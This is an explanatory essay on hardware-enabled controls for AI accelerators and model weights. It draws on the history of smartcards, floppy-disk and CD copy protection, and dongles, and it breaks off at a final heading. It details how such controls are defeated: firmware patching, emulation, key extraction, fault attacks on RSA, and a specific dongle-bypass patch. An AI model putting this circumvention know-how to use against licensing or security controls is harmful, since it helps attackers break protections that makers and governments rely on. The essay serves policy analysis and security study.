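# Hardware-enabled controls on AI chips and model weights, and how well they resist tampering

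## What hardware controls protect, and what physical access gives an attacker

A hardware-enabled control is a rule on how someone may use a chip, or the data inside it, that the hardware itself enforces or reports on. Policy papers call it a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. Pay-television cards, games consoles and printer cartridges have had such controls for decades. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have proposed them for AI accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run AI models.

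In all these cases, a maker, a government or an AI developer wants a device to follow a rule while somebody else holds it. The holder may prefer to break the rule, and can take the device to a workbench where nobody is watching.

Hardware controls are meant to restrict how an AI chip is used and to keep a model's weights secret. A government might want an exported accelerator to stop working without a valid licence, or to show which country it is in. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why hardware looks like a good place for rules. Chips are physical objects from a short list of suppliers, while data and algorithms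 spread around the world as easily as any file. However, anyone who holds a chip can also open it.

### When the holder does not own the secrets

Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, examined what changes when one party carries a computer that contains another party's secrets. They started with an ordinary desktop computer, whose processor, storage, keyboard and screen are all under one owner's control, and conceptually separated these parts in stages until they reached a smartcard. A smartcard is a plastic card with a small processor and some memory but no screen or keyboard, so it depends on the terminal it is plugged into. Up to six parties can be involved: the cardholder, the owner of the data on the card, the owner of the terminal, the card's issuer, its manufacturer and its software developer.

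Schneier and Shostack call each separation of roles a split, and every split introduces an attack that would make no sense without it. People have no reason to steal data from themselves, for example. But when a payment card stores money, the bank owns the balance and the customer carries the card, so a customer who can change the balance can create money.

The relevant split for AI chips is between cardholder and data owner. The card has to protect its contents by itself, with very little control over its surroundings. The attacker chooses the time, place and tools, and can buy several cards and destroy some to learn how the rest work. A legitimate holder also has no deadline, unlike a thief, who has to act before the owner notices the card is missing.

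They preferred removing the split to adding tamper resistance, which they thought less effective and more likely to fail in practice. For example, the holder of a prepaid telephone card that stores credit has a reason to tamper with it. If the card stores only an account number and the balance is kept on the phone company's computer, the holder can't change the balance by altering the card, although a thief may still guess or steal the number. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it keeps its weights in its own data centre and sells only the model's answers. A control on exported chips can't go that far, because it has to bind a holder who may be unwilling. The designer can only reduce how much the control depends on the hardware in the holder's possession.

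O'Gara and colleagues describe the user as attacker as a new threat model for chip security, which has mostly protected users from outsiders. That seems fair for data-centre processors, but the threat was already normal for smartcards. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier (2021) responded to a hacking group's claim to have obtained the console's root keys. He argued that the lessons of 1999 were general and still applied, and said he did not think a hack-proof computer was possible, especially in the hackers' own hands. One claimed break is weak evidence for such a broad view, and the forty-year record of such devices is a better test.

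### Keys, signatures and trusted start-up

Firmware is software stored in the device itself. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as programs and data stored in hardware so that they cannot be rewritten while the programs run, but someone can often rewrite them between runs. Most hardware controls are implemented partly in firmware, so their security depends heavily on who can replace it.

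The usual protection is a digital signature. A signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message. The check fails if even one character has changed. A chip that only checks signatures therefore contains no secret. But it must store the public key in memory that its holder cannot rewrite, because a holder who substituted their own public key could sign any message and the chip would accept it.

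Secure boot builds a start-up process out of such checks. When the power comes on, a small program fixed in the chip at manufacture checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. (Proposed licences for AI chips are close relatives: signed permissions that the chip checks before it runs at full speed.)

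In attestation, the device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and a remote party checks the signature. The chip must therefore contain a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can sign false statements from any computer. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key pair, so that the private key never exists outside the chip, and that a registry keep the public key.

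A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator, even while processing them. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, and some recent GPUs offer it for AI models. TEEs are a natural choice for protecting model weights on a rented machine, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical security of today's TEEs does not address a hostile operator who works unsupervised.

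### Patch, emulate, extract

Attackers have three basic ways past a check, and they recur from floppy disks to AI chips.

Patching means changing the program or firmware so that it skips the check or always passes it. For example, a trial version of a word processor might stop working after thirty days. An instruction in the program compares today's date with the installation date and branches to a message if too much time has passed. Someone who finds and overwrites that branch can keep using the word processor indefinitely.

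Emulation defeats a check by imitating what it tests for, without changing the check itself. Many printers accept only cartridges whose chip gives the right responses, so independent cartridge makers fit chips that give the same responses, and the printer's firmware runs unmodified. Anderson (2020), in the chapter *Tamper Resistance* of *Security Engineering*, points out that both sides are acting lawfully, which helps explain how much money and skill have gone into the contest.

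Key extraction means reading a secret key out of a genuine device to clone or impersonate it. The OmniPod insulin pump, for example, takes commands only from an authorised controller, and the two authenticate each other with secret keys. The attackers in this case were pump owners with a fairly good reason. They were diabetics who could program and wanted to adjust their own treatment, and the Nightscout Foundation, a charity that supports them, wanted the keys. Anderson recounts that his Cambridge colleague Sergei Skorobogatov analysed the pump's chip by reading its memory with an electron microscope.

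Each defence tends to push the attacker to a harder method. Signed firmware and secure boot block simple patching. Emulation gets much harder when the check sends a fresh random number each time and accepts only an answer computed from that number and a secret key, because old answers can't be reused. The attacker can still try to get the key or make the checking circuit fail at the right moment, and physical access helps greatly with both.

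### At a distance and at the bench

A remote attack requires only a connection to the device. Anderson mentions that as late as 2019, state-backed attackers tracked phones by sending text messages that loaded malicious software into their SIM cards. Makers can often fix such a vulnerability with an update. A physical attack requires the device itself, and whoever holds the device can also try every remote attack.

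The mildest physical attack is to read the signals that travel between chips. One early pay-TV card had a separate decryption chip that always computed the key for the current programme and sent it to the main processor, which then checked whether the customer had paid. Pirates got the key by tapping the wire between the two chips.

A side-channel attack recovers a secret without reading it directly. A chip draws slightly different amounts of power for different operations, and some calculations take longer for some keys than for others. With enough measurements of power or timing, an attacker can work out the key. The chip behaves correctly throughout, which is why these attacks surprised designers who had checked only that their chips gave the right answers.

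In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip's supply voltage or clock, or fires a laser at the circuit, hoping to cause a useful error such as a skipped comparison. Such an error can reveal even a key that never leaves the chip. In the RSA signature scheme, the public key includes a number N, the product of two large primes p and q, and anyone who learns the primes can work out the private key. To save time, many devices compute a signature s in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine them. If a fault spoils only the second half, the result is right modulo p and wrong modulo q. If m is the (suitably encoded) message and e is the public exponent, then sᵉ − m is a multiple of p but not of q. The greatest common divisor of sᵉ − m and N is therefore p, so a single faulty signature is enough to recover the private key. Careful programmers prevent this by having the device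 check each signature before releasing it.

The most direct approach is to open the chip by removing its packaging. The attacker can then place fine needles on the internal wiring, photograph the circuit layer by layer, or cut and redraw connections with a focused ion beam, a machine that removes and deposits material at nanometre scale. These instruments aren't rare, because the semiconductor industry needs them to find faults in its own products. Anderson says an ion-beam machine rents for about a hundred dollars an hour, and that the scarce resource is skilled reverse engineers rather than equipment.

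### Resistance, evidence and response

People use "tamper-proof" loosely, but O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for protection that no relevant attacker could afford to defeat. They also define three less demanding properties. Tamper resistance raises the cost of interference beyond the budget of some attackers, though not all. Tamper evidence lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered, but doesn't prevent the interference. Tamper response is the device's reaction when it detects an attack, typically erasing its keys or disabling itself.

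FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, has a similar series of levels. In the table in atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019), the first level requires production-grade components, and the second adds an opaque covering that shows evidence of tampering. The third adds tamper detection and response on covers and doors. The highest requires a complete envelope that detects and responds to tampering, along with measures against fault injection. AMD's primer *Physical Security* describes the response as immediately erasing all unprotected secrets in the device.

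Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device and the holder cares about getting caught. A company that wants to keep buying chips may care a lot, but a state that has decided to ignore an agreement may not, and against such a state only tamper resistance and tamper response help. Tamper response needs power for its electronic alarm, even in storage and transit, and a sensitive alarm will sometimes destroy a device that nobody attacked. Some security modules erase themselves if they get too cold, because freezing can preserve the contents of memory after the power goes off. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and Anderson reports buying modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

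### Breaking one device or all of them

How much a break of one device matters depends on how hard it is to break the next one. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, defines a class break as a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems instead of just one. In his example, someone who picks a mechanical door lock needs skill and time to pick the next one too. A flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let an attacker make a key card that opens every room, and once the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can do the same.

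Attacking n devices costs F + cn, where F is the cost of developing the attack and c is the cost of applying it to each device. In a class break c is close to zero, but in a per-device attack it is large and stays large, perhaps because each chip takes days in a laboratory and some don't survive. Pay-TV cards often shared one universal secret, so a pirate who extracted it could sell clones by the hundred thousand. Spread over 100,000 cards, a million dollars of laboratory work comes to ten dollars a card. Each bank card has its own key, so the same work lets the attacker steal from only one account.

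Designers can therefore limit the damage from key extraction by giving every chip a different key. But a flaw in firmware that all the chips share is still a class break, and an attacker can use a single extracted key in many imitations unless a central system detects the duplicate identity. Anderson argues similarly that if either an accessory or the device it connects to goes online at least occasionally, the hardware needs much less protection than a satellite-TV card did.

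Controls on chip usage benefit from the number of chips an attacker would have to unlock. Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators in an example from O'Gara and colleagues. If defeating a usage control always cost $10,000 per chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion, and a government might reasonably call that control a success even though any individual chip could be broken. Model weights lack this protection because an attacker needs only one copy, from the few machines that together hold it, and can afford to spend millions of dollars and ruin the hardware to get it. A maker can also repair a broken usage control in the next generation of chips, but nobody can recall weights once they have been copied.

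## Disks that were meant to be uncopyable, 1979 to the 2000s

Companies that sold software on floppy disks had the same problem that AI developers now have with weights, which is that a pirate needed only one working copy. The software companies were worse off in one way because they gave every customer both the program and the code meant to protect it. The customer's computer could also copy an ordinary disk in a few minutes. Publishers responded by adding a feature to their disks that a home drive could detect but not write. The program checked for the feature when it started and would not run without it.

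### How a floppy disk stores data

A floppy disk is a thin plastic disc with a magnetic coating. The drive stores data on it in concentric rings called tracks, each divided into sectors. The standard IBM PC disk of the mid-1980s had 40 tracks on each side and nine 512-byte sectors on each track, or 360 kilobytes in all.

Nerdly Pleasures, a blog on old PC games, describes the layout. Each sector starts with a header of four numbers: the track, the side, the sector number (its ID) and a size code. A size code of n stands for 128 × 2ⁿ bytes, so a normal 512-byte sector has n = 2. A gap of filler bytes follows the header, then the data, a two-byte checksum and another gap. The gaps allow for small differences between drives. Special marks show where each header and data block begins, and they break the encoding rules for ordinary data so they can't be mistaken for it.

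The controller, the chip that operates the drive, computes the checksum by treating the data as a polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1, dividing it by x¹⁶ + x¹² + x⁵ + 1 and keeping the remainder. It repeats the calculation when it reads the sector and reports an error if the results differ. But MartyPC's *PC Floppy Copy Protection* (2024), a series of articles by the developer of a PC emulator, points out that the computer has already received all the data when the controller reports the error. A program can therefore still read a sector with a bad checksum.

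An ordinary copying program such as DISKCOPY, which came with the PC's operating system, reads the standard sectors of every track and writes their contents to a normally formatted disk. It doesn't copy sectors with unusual numbers or the gaps. Bad checksums aren't copied either, because the controller calculates a correct one for whatever it writes and has no command for writing a wrong one. Factory duplicating machines didn't have these limits. The Formaster Series One, which cost at least $25,400, produced up to 326 disks an hour and could add copy protection to each one.

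### Microsoft Adventure

In late 1979 Microsoft released *Microsoft Adventure*, a text game for the Radio Shack TRS-80 home computer, on a disk with unusual track numbers to prevent copying. *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* (2016), an article on the history blog The Digital Antiquarian, explains the scheme. The TRS-80 normally numbered a disk's tracks from 0 to 34. The game disk kept the normal track 0, because the computer had to start from it, but numbered the others 127, 125, 123 and so on down to 61. A small program at the start of the disk changed the computer's disk routines to use these numbers. Without that change, a copying program couldn't find where the sectors began and ended.

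Nick Andrew, an Australian teenager, rewrote the standard formatting and copying programs to use the unusual numbers and had a duplicate after about two days. Smith (2022) quotes him in *Floppy Copy Classics* recalling that he had first spent about four days finishing the game. Andrew then realized that his copier could read the unusual numbers and write normal ones. He did this and removed the special start-up code, which left an ordinary disk that anyone could copy with everyday tools. In the terms used earlier, duplicating the protected disk was a per-device attack, and producing the cracked version was a class break.

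### What the program read, and what it expected

IBM's edition of the spreadsheet Multiplan 1.00 had one of the simplest copy-protection checks. In PCjs' *Copy Protection* (2019), emulator developer Jeff Parsons reports finding only one oddity on the disk, on track 11, where the eighth sector had the ID 61 instead of 8. The program evidently looked for sector 61, which an ordinary copy would lack. Parsons changed that one ID in his disk image, and the program ran.

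Microsoft Word 1.15 had its copy protection on the last track of its disk, where Parsons found twelve sectors instead of nine. Eleven were half the usual length, and the fifth had a deliberately wrong checksum. The program checked for the error this caused when the sector was read. An ordinary copy would have the same data but no error. Microsoft also put a message in these sectors for anyone who examined them, warning that software thieves were unlikely ever to get a job in the industry.

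MartyPC's analysis of the copy-protection check in Sierra's first IBM PC version of the game *King's Quest* shows how a failed read could count as a pass. The header of sector 1 on track 6 gives a length of 256 bytes, but 512 bytes of data follow it. The program first asks for the sector through the PC's built-in disk routines, which always request 512 bytes. The controller ignores any sector whose header gives a different size, so an original disk returns "sector not found". If the read succeeds, the program treats the disk as a copy. Otherwise it reads the whole track with a command that ignores the sizes in the headers, and checks that the 512th byte is F7 in hexadecimal.

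Softguard Systems' Superlok stored a key on the disk. Sierra's later games and some versions of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet used it. On the Sierra disks that MartyPC examined, the first sector of track 6 has a stated length of 8,192 bytes, more than the track can hold, and seven other sectors lie inside it. Reading the big sector returns everything on the track as plain data, including the headers of the inner sectors. The program read the seven inner sectors first and then took a 128-byte key from the big one. Copying the big sector as plain data would lose the inner ones, because the controller would write their special marks as ordinary bytes.

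The loader used the key to unlock the game in blocks of 128 bytes. It flipped each bit of the first block where the key had a 1, then rotated the key by one bit and did the same to the next block. A cracker who skipped the check was therefore left with a scrambled program. DOS Days' *Game Cracking Software* says instead that Superlok kept its data in the gaps between sectors, where a PC controller could not normally write. Nerdly Pleasures describes reading a key from the gaps as a protection method, but MartyPC's disks had the key in the oversized sector.

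Vault Corporation's Prolok, which went on sale in 1983, relied on a factory process that damaged a small spot of the disk's magnetic coating so that the spot could no longer hold data. MartyPC found that the damage affected only the coating on one side, although many people believed that Vault burned a hole through the disk with a laser. Publishers bought the damaged disks for $1 to about $3 each, and Vault's software encrypted the publisher's program and wrapped it in a protective loader. Ashton-Tate used Prolok for its database program dBASE III and invested $500,000 in Vault.

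To run dBASE III 1.0 on his emulator, Parsons had to work out how the program checked for an original disk. PCjs' *Copy Protection and Preservation* places the damage on the original disk at track 39, sector 5, near the 272nd byte. The program wrote new data to that sector and read it back. On an original disk, the new data stopped within about ten bytes of the expected place, and the rest of the sector was unchanged. On a copy, the new data filled the whole sector, and the program stopped with the message "Unauthorized Duplicate". A normal drive couldn't reproduce the damage because it could only write data to the disk.

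MartyPC opened an unused packet of Prolok disks, which Vault had advertised as "the end of software piracy," and protected a game with one of them. Any other disk from the packet would unlock the game too, because all of them had the damage in the same places. Someone who bought one product could have used its disk to run a pirated copy of another, unless the publisher had bought differently marked disks for each.

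### Finding the check and patching it

All of these protections relied on code running on the customer's computer to check the disk. retro.co.za's *MS-DOS Copy Protection* describes a major weakness: the computer must be able to read the first sector unaided, so a determined person can trace everything from there. The Apple II made tracing particularly easy. 4am, a pseudonymous cracker and preservationist, notes that the machine's built-in start-up code still worked when copied into ordinary memory, where a cracker could add instructions to run before the disk's own program took over.

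On the PC, most programs reached the disk through interrupt 13h, an entry in a table of addresses at the bottom of memory. A cracker could replace that address with the address of a routine that recorded each request before passing it on, and a request for sector 61 would stand out. A cracker could also search the program for the text of its error message, find the instruction that displayed it and work back to the branch that led there. A third method was to run the program one instruction at a time in a debugger. After each instruction, the processor jumped to another address from the same table, which let the debugger show what had changed.

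Copy-protection programmers tried to disable debuggers. Parsons found that Word wrote zeros over the single-step address, which debuggers use to run a program one instruction at a time, and checked thousands of instructions later that the zeros were still there. If they weren't, Word displayed "The tree of evil bears bitter fruit" and claimed to be destroying the program disk. Prolok decrypted itself piece by piece so that the whole program was never readable at once. MartyPC got through at least five layers of this encryption and also found code that searched the screen for the names of two rival copying products.

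These defences slowed crackers down, but only one cracker had to succeed, because other people could then use the patch without knowing how to make one. Parsons defeated dBASE III's protection in the 1980s. He stopped it from disabling his debugger, followed it to the point where it checked whether the disk was genuine, and patched that check. Cisin (2021) recalls in a mailing-list post, *The Prolok Saga*, that Vault didn't write new software for each client, so making a patch was fairly easy once somebody had done the disassembly.

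Encryption helped little when the publisher reused the key. Sierra put the same protected track on every game that used Superlok. Its loader also contained the label "keyOfs" just before the number that gave the key's position on the track (zero in *King's Quest*). A cracker could store the extracted key in the loader and change one byte to skip the disk check, although most distributed the decrypted game instead.

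Crackers could remove the copy protection from the Apple II game *Ultima III* (1983) using the game's own disk routine. The sector markings on the start-up disk varied across the disk according to a table in that routine. The routine also had to read an ordinary second disk, which it recognised by its volume number. *A Pirate’s Life for Me, Part 3* describes how a cracker could save the routine from memory and install it in the normal operating system. An ordinary copying program could then use the routine to read the protected disk and write an unprotected copy.

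### Copying the mark or imitating it

Patching each new program took skill, so companies sold products that handled whole families of copy protection. Bit copiers such as Copy II PC, from Central Point Software, tried to reproduce the low-level layout of a disk. Some copiers could produce bad checksums by resetting the controller at exactly the right moment during a write. Electronic Arts used a track with 96 sector IDs, and MartyPC suggests the number may have been meant to make that timing practically impossible.

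Central Point later sold the Option Board, an expansion card that sat between the drive and its controller and recorded the magnetic signal directly. It could reproduce many disks that defeated software copiers, including ones with bad checksums, overlapping sectors and data in the gaps. The Deluxe version could also imitate Prolok's damage. Nerdly Pleasures says that Central Point disabled copying of certain protections in some versions of the software, depending on which company was threatening to sue at the time.

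Emulating the damaged sector was a cheaper way to defeat Prolok. Quaid Software of Toronto sold a copying program, CopyWrite, with a feature called RAMKEY. After copying the protected disk, a user loaded RAMKEY into memory, where it intercepted calls to the PC's disk routines (interrupt 13h) and returned the results that a damaged sector would have given. MartyPC tested RAMKEY on a game protected with a 1989 version of Prolok, and the copy ran. The code in the original dBASE III had bypassed the disk routines and operated the controller directly. Superlok 3.0 did the same, which made this kind of interception harder.

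An emulator has to imitate everything that the check measures. After MartyPC added the damaged area to his emulator, Prolok still rejected the emulated disk. Prolok also repeatedly requested the next sector ID to pass under the drive's head, and the emulator returned the same ID each time, which no spinning disk would do. He made the ID advance with each request, and Prolok then accepted the disk.

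### Vault v. Quaid

Quaid released RAMKEY in September 1983. Vault responded by changing Prolok in 1984, and Quaid adapted RAMKEY in turn the same year. In 1985 Vault sued Quaid for $100 million. It claimed that Quaid had infringed its copyright by analysing Prolok, by helping customers make unauthorised copies and by using part of its code. Vault also relied on a Louisiana law that let publishers forbid disassembly in a licence.

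In *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software, Ltd* (Reavley, 1988), a federal appeals court rejected all of these claims. US copyright law allowed the owner of a program to copy it into memory as an essential step in using it. Vault argued that this covered only the use the publisher intended, but the court found no such limit in the statute. One version of RAMKEY contained about 30 characters from Prolok, out of some 50 pages of source code, which the court considered insignificant. The court also held that federal copyright law overrode the Louisiana provision on disassembly.

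The hardest question was whether Quaid was responsible for its customers' piracy. Quaid admitted knowing that people used the product for unauthorised copying, and its owner, Robert McQuaid, testified that RAMKEY's only purpose was to duplicate protected programs. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 1984, in a case about Sony's video recorders, that a seller isn't liable for a product capable of substantial lawful uses. The law also let owners make archival copies. Vault showed that a copy made without RAMKEY could restore an erased original disk. But such a copy was useless if the disk was lost or broken, and the court held that owners could guard against that too. It acknowledged that Vault's narrower reading of the law had some appeal but said the company should take it to Congress.

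### Optical discs and the law of 1998

CD-ROMs were difficult to copy until cheap recorders became common in the late 1990s, and then publishers returned to the same ideas. SafeDisc, which appeared in 1998, at first relied on deliberately unreadable sectors. Later versions added "weak" sectors, which were hard to write. A CD stores each byte as a longer pattern of pits and flat areas, which must stay roughly in balance for the laser to read them reliably. The weak sectors contained data whose patterns upset this balance. A pressing plant could produce them correctly, but many home recorders could not. The program checked that it could read these sectors without errors, and a bad copy failed the check.

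Later versions of SecuROM, a Sony product, measured the physical position of data on the disc. A CD stores its data along a single spiral, so the time a drive takes to get from one sector to another reveals the angle between them. Discs pressed from the same master share these angles. A blank recordable disc has a moulded groove with slightly different spacing, so the same data sits at different angles on a copy.

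Both products also encrypted the game's program inside a wrapper, which decrypted it only after the disc had passed the check. Crackers ran the game with a genuine disc, saved the decrypted program from memory and rebuilt it without the check. Other users ran virtual drives such as Daemon Tools and Alcohol 120%, which made a file on the hard disk appear to Windows as a disc in a drive. The file could record the original disc's bad sectors and timings, which the virtual drive then reproduced. Protection companies began making their software detect virtual drives and refuse to run alongside them, so the makers of virtual drives disguised their products. SecuROM's measurement was physically sound, but the program received the result through software that the user could replace.

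Congress gave publishers the protection that the Vault court had declined to give when it passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 1998. Section 1201 of the Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately bans selling or distributing a tool if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has only limited commercial value for anything else, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. The section has exceptions, including some for interoperability and encryption research.

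Under the new law, a copying tool was no longer legal just because it could make lawful backups. In 2004 a federal court in California stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software, despite the company's argument that its customers were backing up films they owned. Cisin thinks Vault might have won after 1998, which seems right given McQuaid's testimony about RAMKEY. The Act mainly threatened companies that sold tools openly. The anonymous groups that gave away cracked games were much harder to find, and the Act did not make any disc technically harder to copy.

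### Whether delay was enough

Some people in the industry never expected protection to last. In 1985 Dale Hillman, the president of XOR Software, compared it to a lock that anyone with the right tools could pick. *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* reports that few schemes survived more than a day or two against experienced crackers, and that even successful ones usually gained only weeks or months. That delay could still be worthwhile for a game, because game sales tend to come early. Other publishers used a basic check to stop casual copying and spent their money on the game.

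The best evidence for delay is *Dungeon Master*, which FTL released for the Atari ST in December 1987. One sector on the disk was numbered 247, which an ST drive physically could not write. Another contained a "fuzzy" bit, which a drive would read sometimes as 0 and sometimes as 1. The program read the bit repeatedly and accepted the disk only if the value changed, which it never did on a copy. FTL repeated the check in about half a dozen places, including one inside the graphics file. After a failed check, the game seemed to run normally for some minutes before becoming unstable. Many supposed cracks therefore circulated before anyone noticed that they didn't work, and a complete crack took more than a year.

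Doug Bell, who wrote the game and the software part of its protection, said that FTL sold more than one copy for every two Atari STs. He concluded that piracy costs developers real money and that secure protection is viable. The game was exceptionally popular, however, and The Digital Antiquarian describes it as something of an aberration. Nobody knows how many copies an unprotected version would have sold. Still, a year of delay was clearly useful to FTL, though it would be less useful for a control on AI chips that stay in service for several years.

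Copy protection also annoyed paying customers. RapidLok, a system for the Commodore 64, strained disk drives so noisily that many users believed it was damaging them, though nobody proved it. Early versions of Vault's Prolok erased some legitimate disks because of compatibility problems. In late 1984 Vault announced Prolok Plus, which would respond to a suspected copy by erasing the user's hard disk or planting a "worm". MartyPC found no product that used it, but the public was furious and Ashton-Tate dropped Prolok altogether.

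Microsoft dropped some of its protection in 1985, and other publishers followed in 1986. Lotus later tried a milder approach with 1-2-3. OS/2 Museum describes an installation disk that wrote a permanent signature on itself when the buyer first used it, a form of tamper evidence. Owners could copy the signed disk, but the copies carried the signature, so anyone who passed them around risked embarrassment or prosecution. Smith considers online activation, in which the program contacts the publisher's server, ultimately one of the most effective methods. Before most customers had an internet connection, sellers of expensive software often used a dongle, a small device that plugged into the computer and could store its own secret.

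## Dongles, 1980 to 2026

Wordcraft, a word processor for the Commodore PET computer, wouldn't run without a small device that came with it and plugged into the port for an external cassette recorder. The blog Neatorama repeats a claim that Wordcraft was the first program to use a dongle, in 1980, and gives the device's size as about two cubic inches. The date may be slightly late, because Ismail, a computer collector looking for a copy, dated the program to about 1978 or 1979.

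Customers could copy a dongle-protected program freely, whether to make backups or to put it on a second computer, but could run it only on the machine with the dongle attached. Anderson explains in *Copyright and DRM* (2020), another chapter of his book, that software for larger computers often checked the processor's serial number. Early microcomputers didn't have one, so publishers used dongles to supply one. Collberg says in *Software Protection* (2014), a university lecture, that only very expensive programs still use dongles, because they cost money to make and ship and have to be replaced when they are lost or their batteries go flat.

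The simplest dongles only held a serial number, according to Anderson. The most common type computed an answer to a number that the program sent, and some expensive ones ran a critical part of the program. The designs got stronger roughly in that order, but at least one publisher was still relying on a dongle that always gave the same answer in the 1990s.

### A four-byte patch

In 2026 the programmer Dmitry Brant helped an accounting firm move off software it had used for four decades. The software ran on a Windows 98 computer and needed a dongle in the parallel port, the socket then used for printers. Brant (2026), in *Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle*, traced this requirement to Software West's compiler for RPG, an old IBM business language. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into instructions a computer can run. This compiler needed the dongle, and so did every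 program it built.

Brant copied the computer's disk and ran the software in an emulator, without the dongle. The editor supplied with the compiler paused for a couple of seconds, then stopped with the message "No dongle, no edit". The pause suggested that the editor was trying to reach the parallel port. Programs on PCs of that period accessed the port with two processor instructions, *in* and *out*. Brant looked for them in a disassembly, a readable listing of the program's instructions, and found them in a separate block of only 144 bytes.

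The routine in this block looked up the address of the first parallel port, then repeatedly wrote values to the port, read its status and collected the replies in BX, a 16-bit storage slot in the processor. BX contained the result when the routine finished. Brant noticed that the routine took no input from the code that called it. The result should therefore be the same every time, however complicated the exchange with the dongle was, and a constant could replace the dongle.

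Brant overwrote the start of the routine with two instructions, one to put a number in BX and one to return. His first guess, 1234 in hexadecimal, didn't work, but the program now failed at once instead of after a few seconds, so he evidently had the right routine. A closer reading showed that BH, the high byte of BX, could only be 76. That left one unknown byte, with 256 possible values. He wrote a script that put each value into the program, ran it and checked the output, and found that the correct value was 6.

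The finished patch was the four bytes BB 06 76 CB. BB loads the next two bytes into BX, low byte first, which gives 7606, and CB returns to the caller. This method did not require the dongle. Even without the clue about BH, trying all 65,536 values at three seconds each would have taken only a little over two days.

The other programs in the compiler suite contained the same routine. The compiler also copied the routine from its own file into each program it built, so the patched compiler produced programs that already had the patch. Brant acknowledges that he may have missed something, or that Software West may have used a better dongle badly. The second explanation seems plausible to me because the routine sent the dongle a fixed series of values, and a different series might have produced a different reply.

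### Recording the answers

A fixed result is easy to replace, so the next step was to make the dongle's answer depend on a number that the program chose, called a challenge. *Dongle reverse engineering* (Zafer, 1997), a cracker's tutorial, describes how this worked in HASP, a widely used family of dongles from the Israeli company Aladdin. The program sent the dongle two passwords and a seed between 0 and 65,535, and received four codes that depended on the seed.

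An attacker with temporary access to such a dongle can record its answer to every challenge. A 16-bit challenge has 65,536 possible values. If each answer is also 16 bits, the whole table takes 128 KiB, which would have fitted on a 1980s floppy disk. Recording it takes about eleven minutes at a hundred queries a second. A HASP table would have been four times as large, assuming 16 bits for each of the four codes. An emulator then answers each challenge from the table, and the program runs unmodified.

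Nobody can build a table of every answer to a 64-bit challenge, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Recording the answers at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years, and storing them at eight bytes each would fill almost 150 million one-terabyte disks.

However, the attacker only has to record the challenges that the program uses. The program must check the dongle's answer. If it can't compute the answer itself, its publisher has to store challenges and their answers in it beforehand, perhaps fifty pairs, and the attacker then needs a table of only fifty entries. If the program can compute the answer, it must contain the dongle's secret, and someone with a debugger can find it. A digital signature avoids both problems, but the attacker can replace the public key, because it is in a file on the attacker's own computer.

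The dongle's calculation must also be hard to work out from its inputs and outputs. Collberg's lecture includes a simplified model of a HASP, which encrypts a 64-bit number by combining it with a fixed key using exclusive or (XOR), the bit-flipping operation that Superlok used. Applying XOR to the number and its encrypted form gives the key, so an attacker who records one such pair can answer every challenge.

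Collberg presumably chose XOR to keep the example short, but the real HASP used something similar to hide the contents of its memory. *xDEAD:xBEEF*, an essay on the same cracking site as Zafer's tutorial, gives the method. For the first eight words of memory, the hidden form was

c = m ⊕ p ⊕ a ⊕ k,

where ⊕ means XOR, m is the original word, p is the first part of the password, a is the word's address and k is a constant. Erased words contain FFFF in hexadecimal. Anyone who saw the hidden form of an erased word therefore knew everything in the equation except p, and could solve for it.

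HASP and its main rival, Sentinel, now both belong to the French company Thales. Its current dongles use AES, a standard cipher with no known practical break. Thales' *Elements of Sentinel LDK Protection* says the 128-bit encryption keys never leave the device. The program and the dongle also encrypt their messages with a different key in each session, so a recording of one session can't be replayed in another.

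### Emulators for HASP and Sentinel

Crackers were emulating or removing commercial dongles by the late 1990s. An editor's note to Bajunny's *Undocumented HASP* (1998) called Aladdin's scheme rather trivial and said Russian programmers had already automated its removal. Crackers like to boast, so these claims may be exaggerated, and the note doesn't show how many programs the removal tools worked on.

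By the 2000s people were selling emulators openly. Collberg quotes a website that offered "100% perfect" emulators for HASP4, HASP HL, Sentinel SuperPro and Hardlock dongles. Prices depended on the type of protection, not the price of the program, which made sense if most of the work was in understanding the dongle. Another emulator supported the newer HASP HL only in the mode that imitated a HASP4, which suggests that compatibility with old software gave attackers a way around the newer cipher.

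An advertisement is weak evidence that a product works as promised, but the manufacturer also treats emulation as a common attack. Thales' *Types of Attack and Their Sentinel LDK Defense* distinguishes emulators that only replay recorded calls from ones that reproduce the whole dongle, including its encryption. Building a complete emulator requires the encryption key. Most emulators replace the driver, the software that carries messages between the program and the dongle, so they can do little if all the messages they receive are freshly encrypted.

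The attacker can still try to extract the key from the dongle, using chip-level methods developed to attack smartcards. Thales says cloning a dongle is extremely costly because it takes special tools and expertise, and the attacker must then manufacture the copies. Thales also encrypts each dongle's memory to match that dongle's controller, so copying the memory into another dongle doesn't produce a working clone. A single customer would rarely find such an attack worthwhile, because the program itself is easier to change.

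### The code that reads the answer

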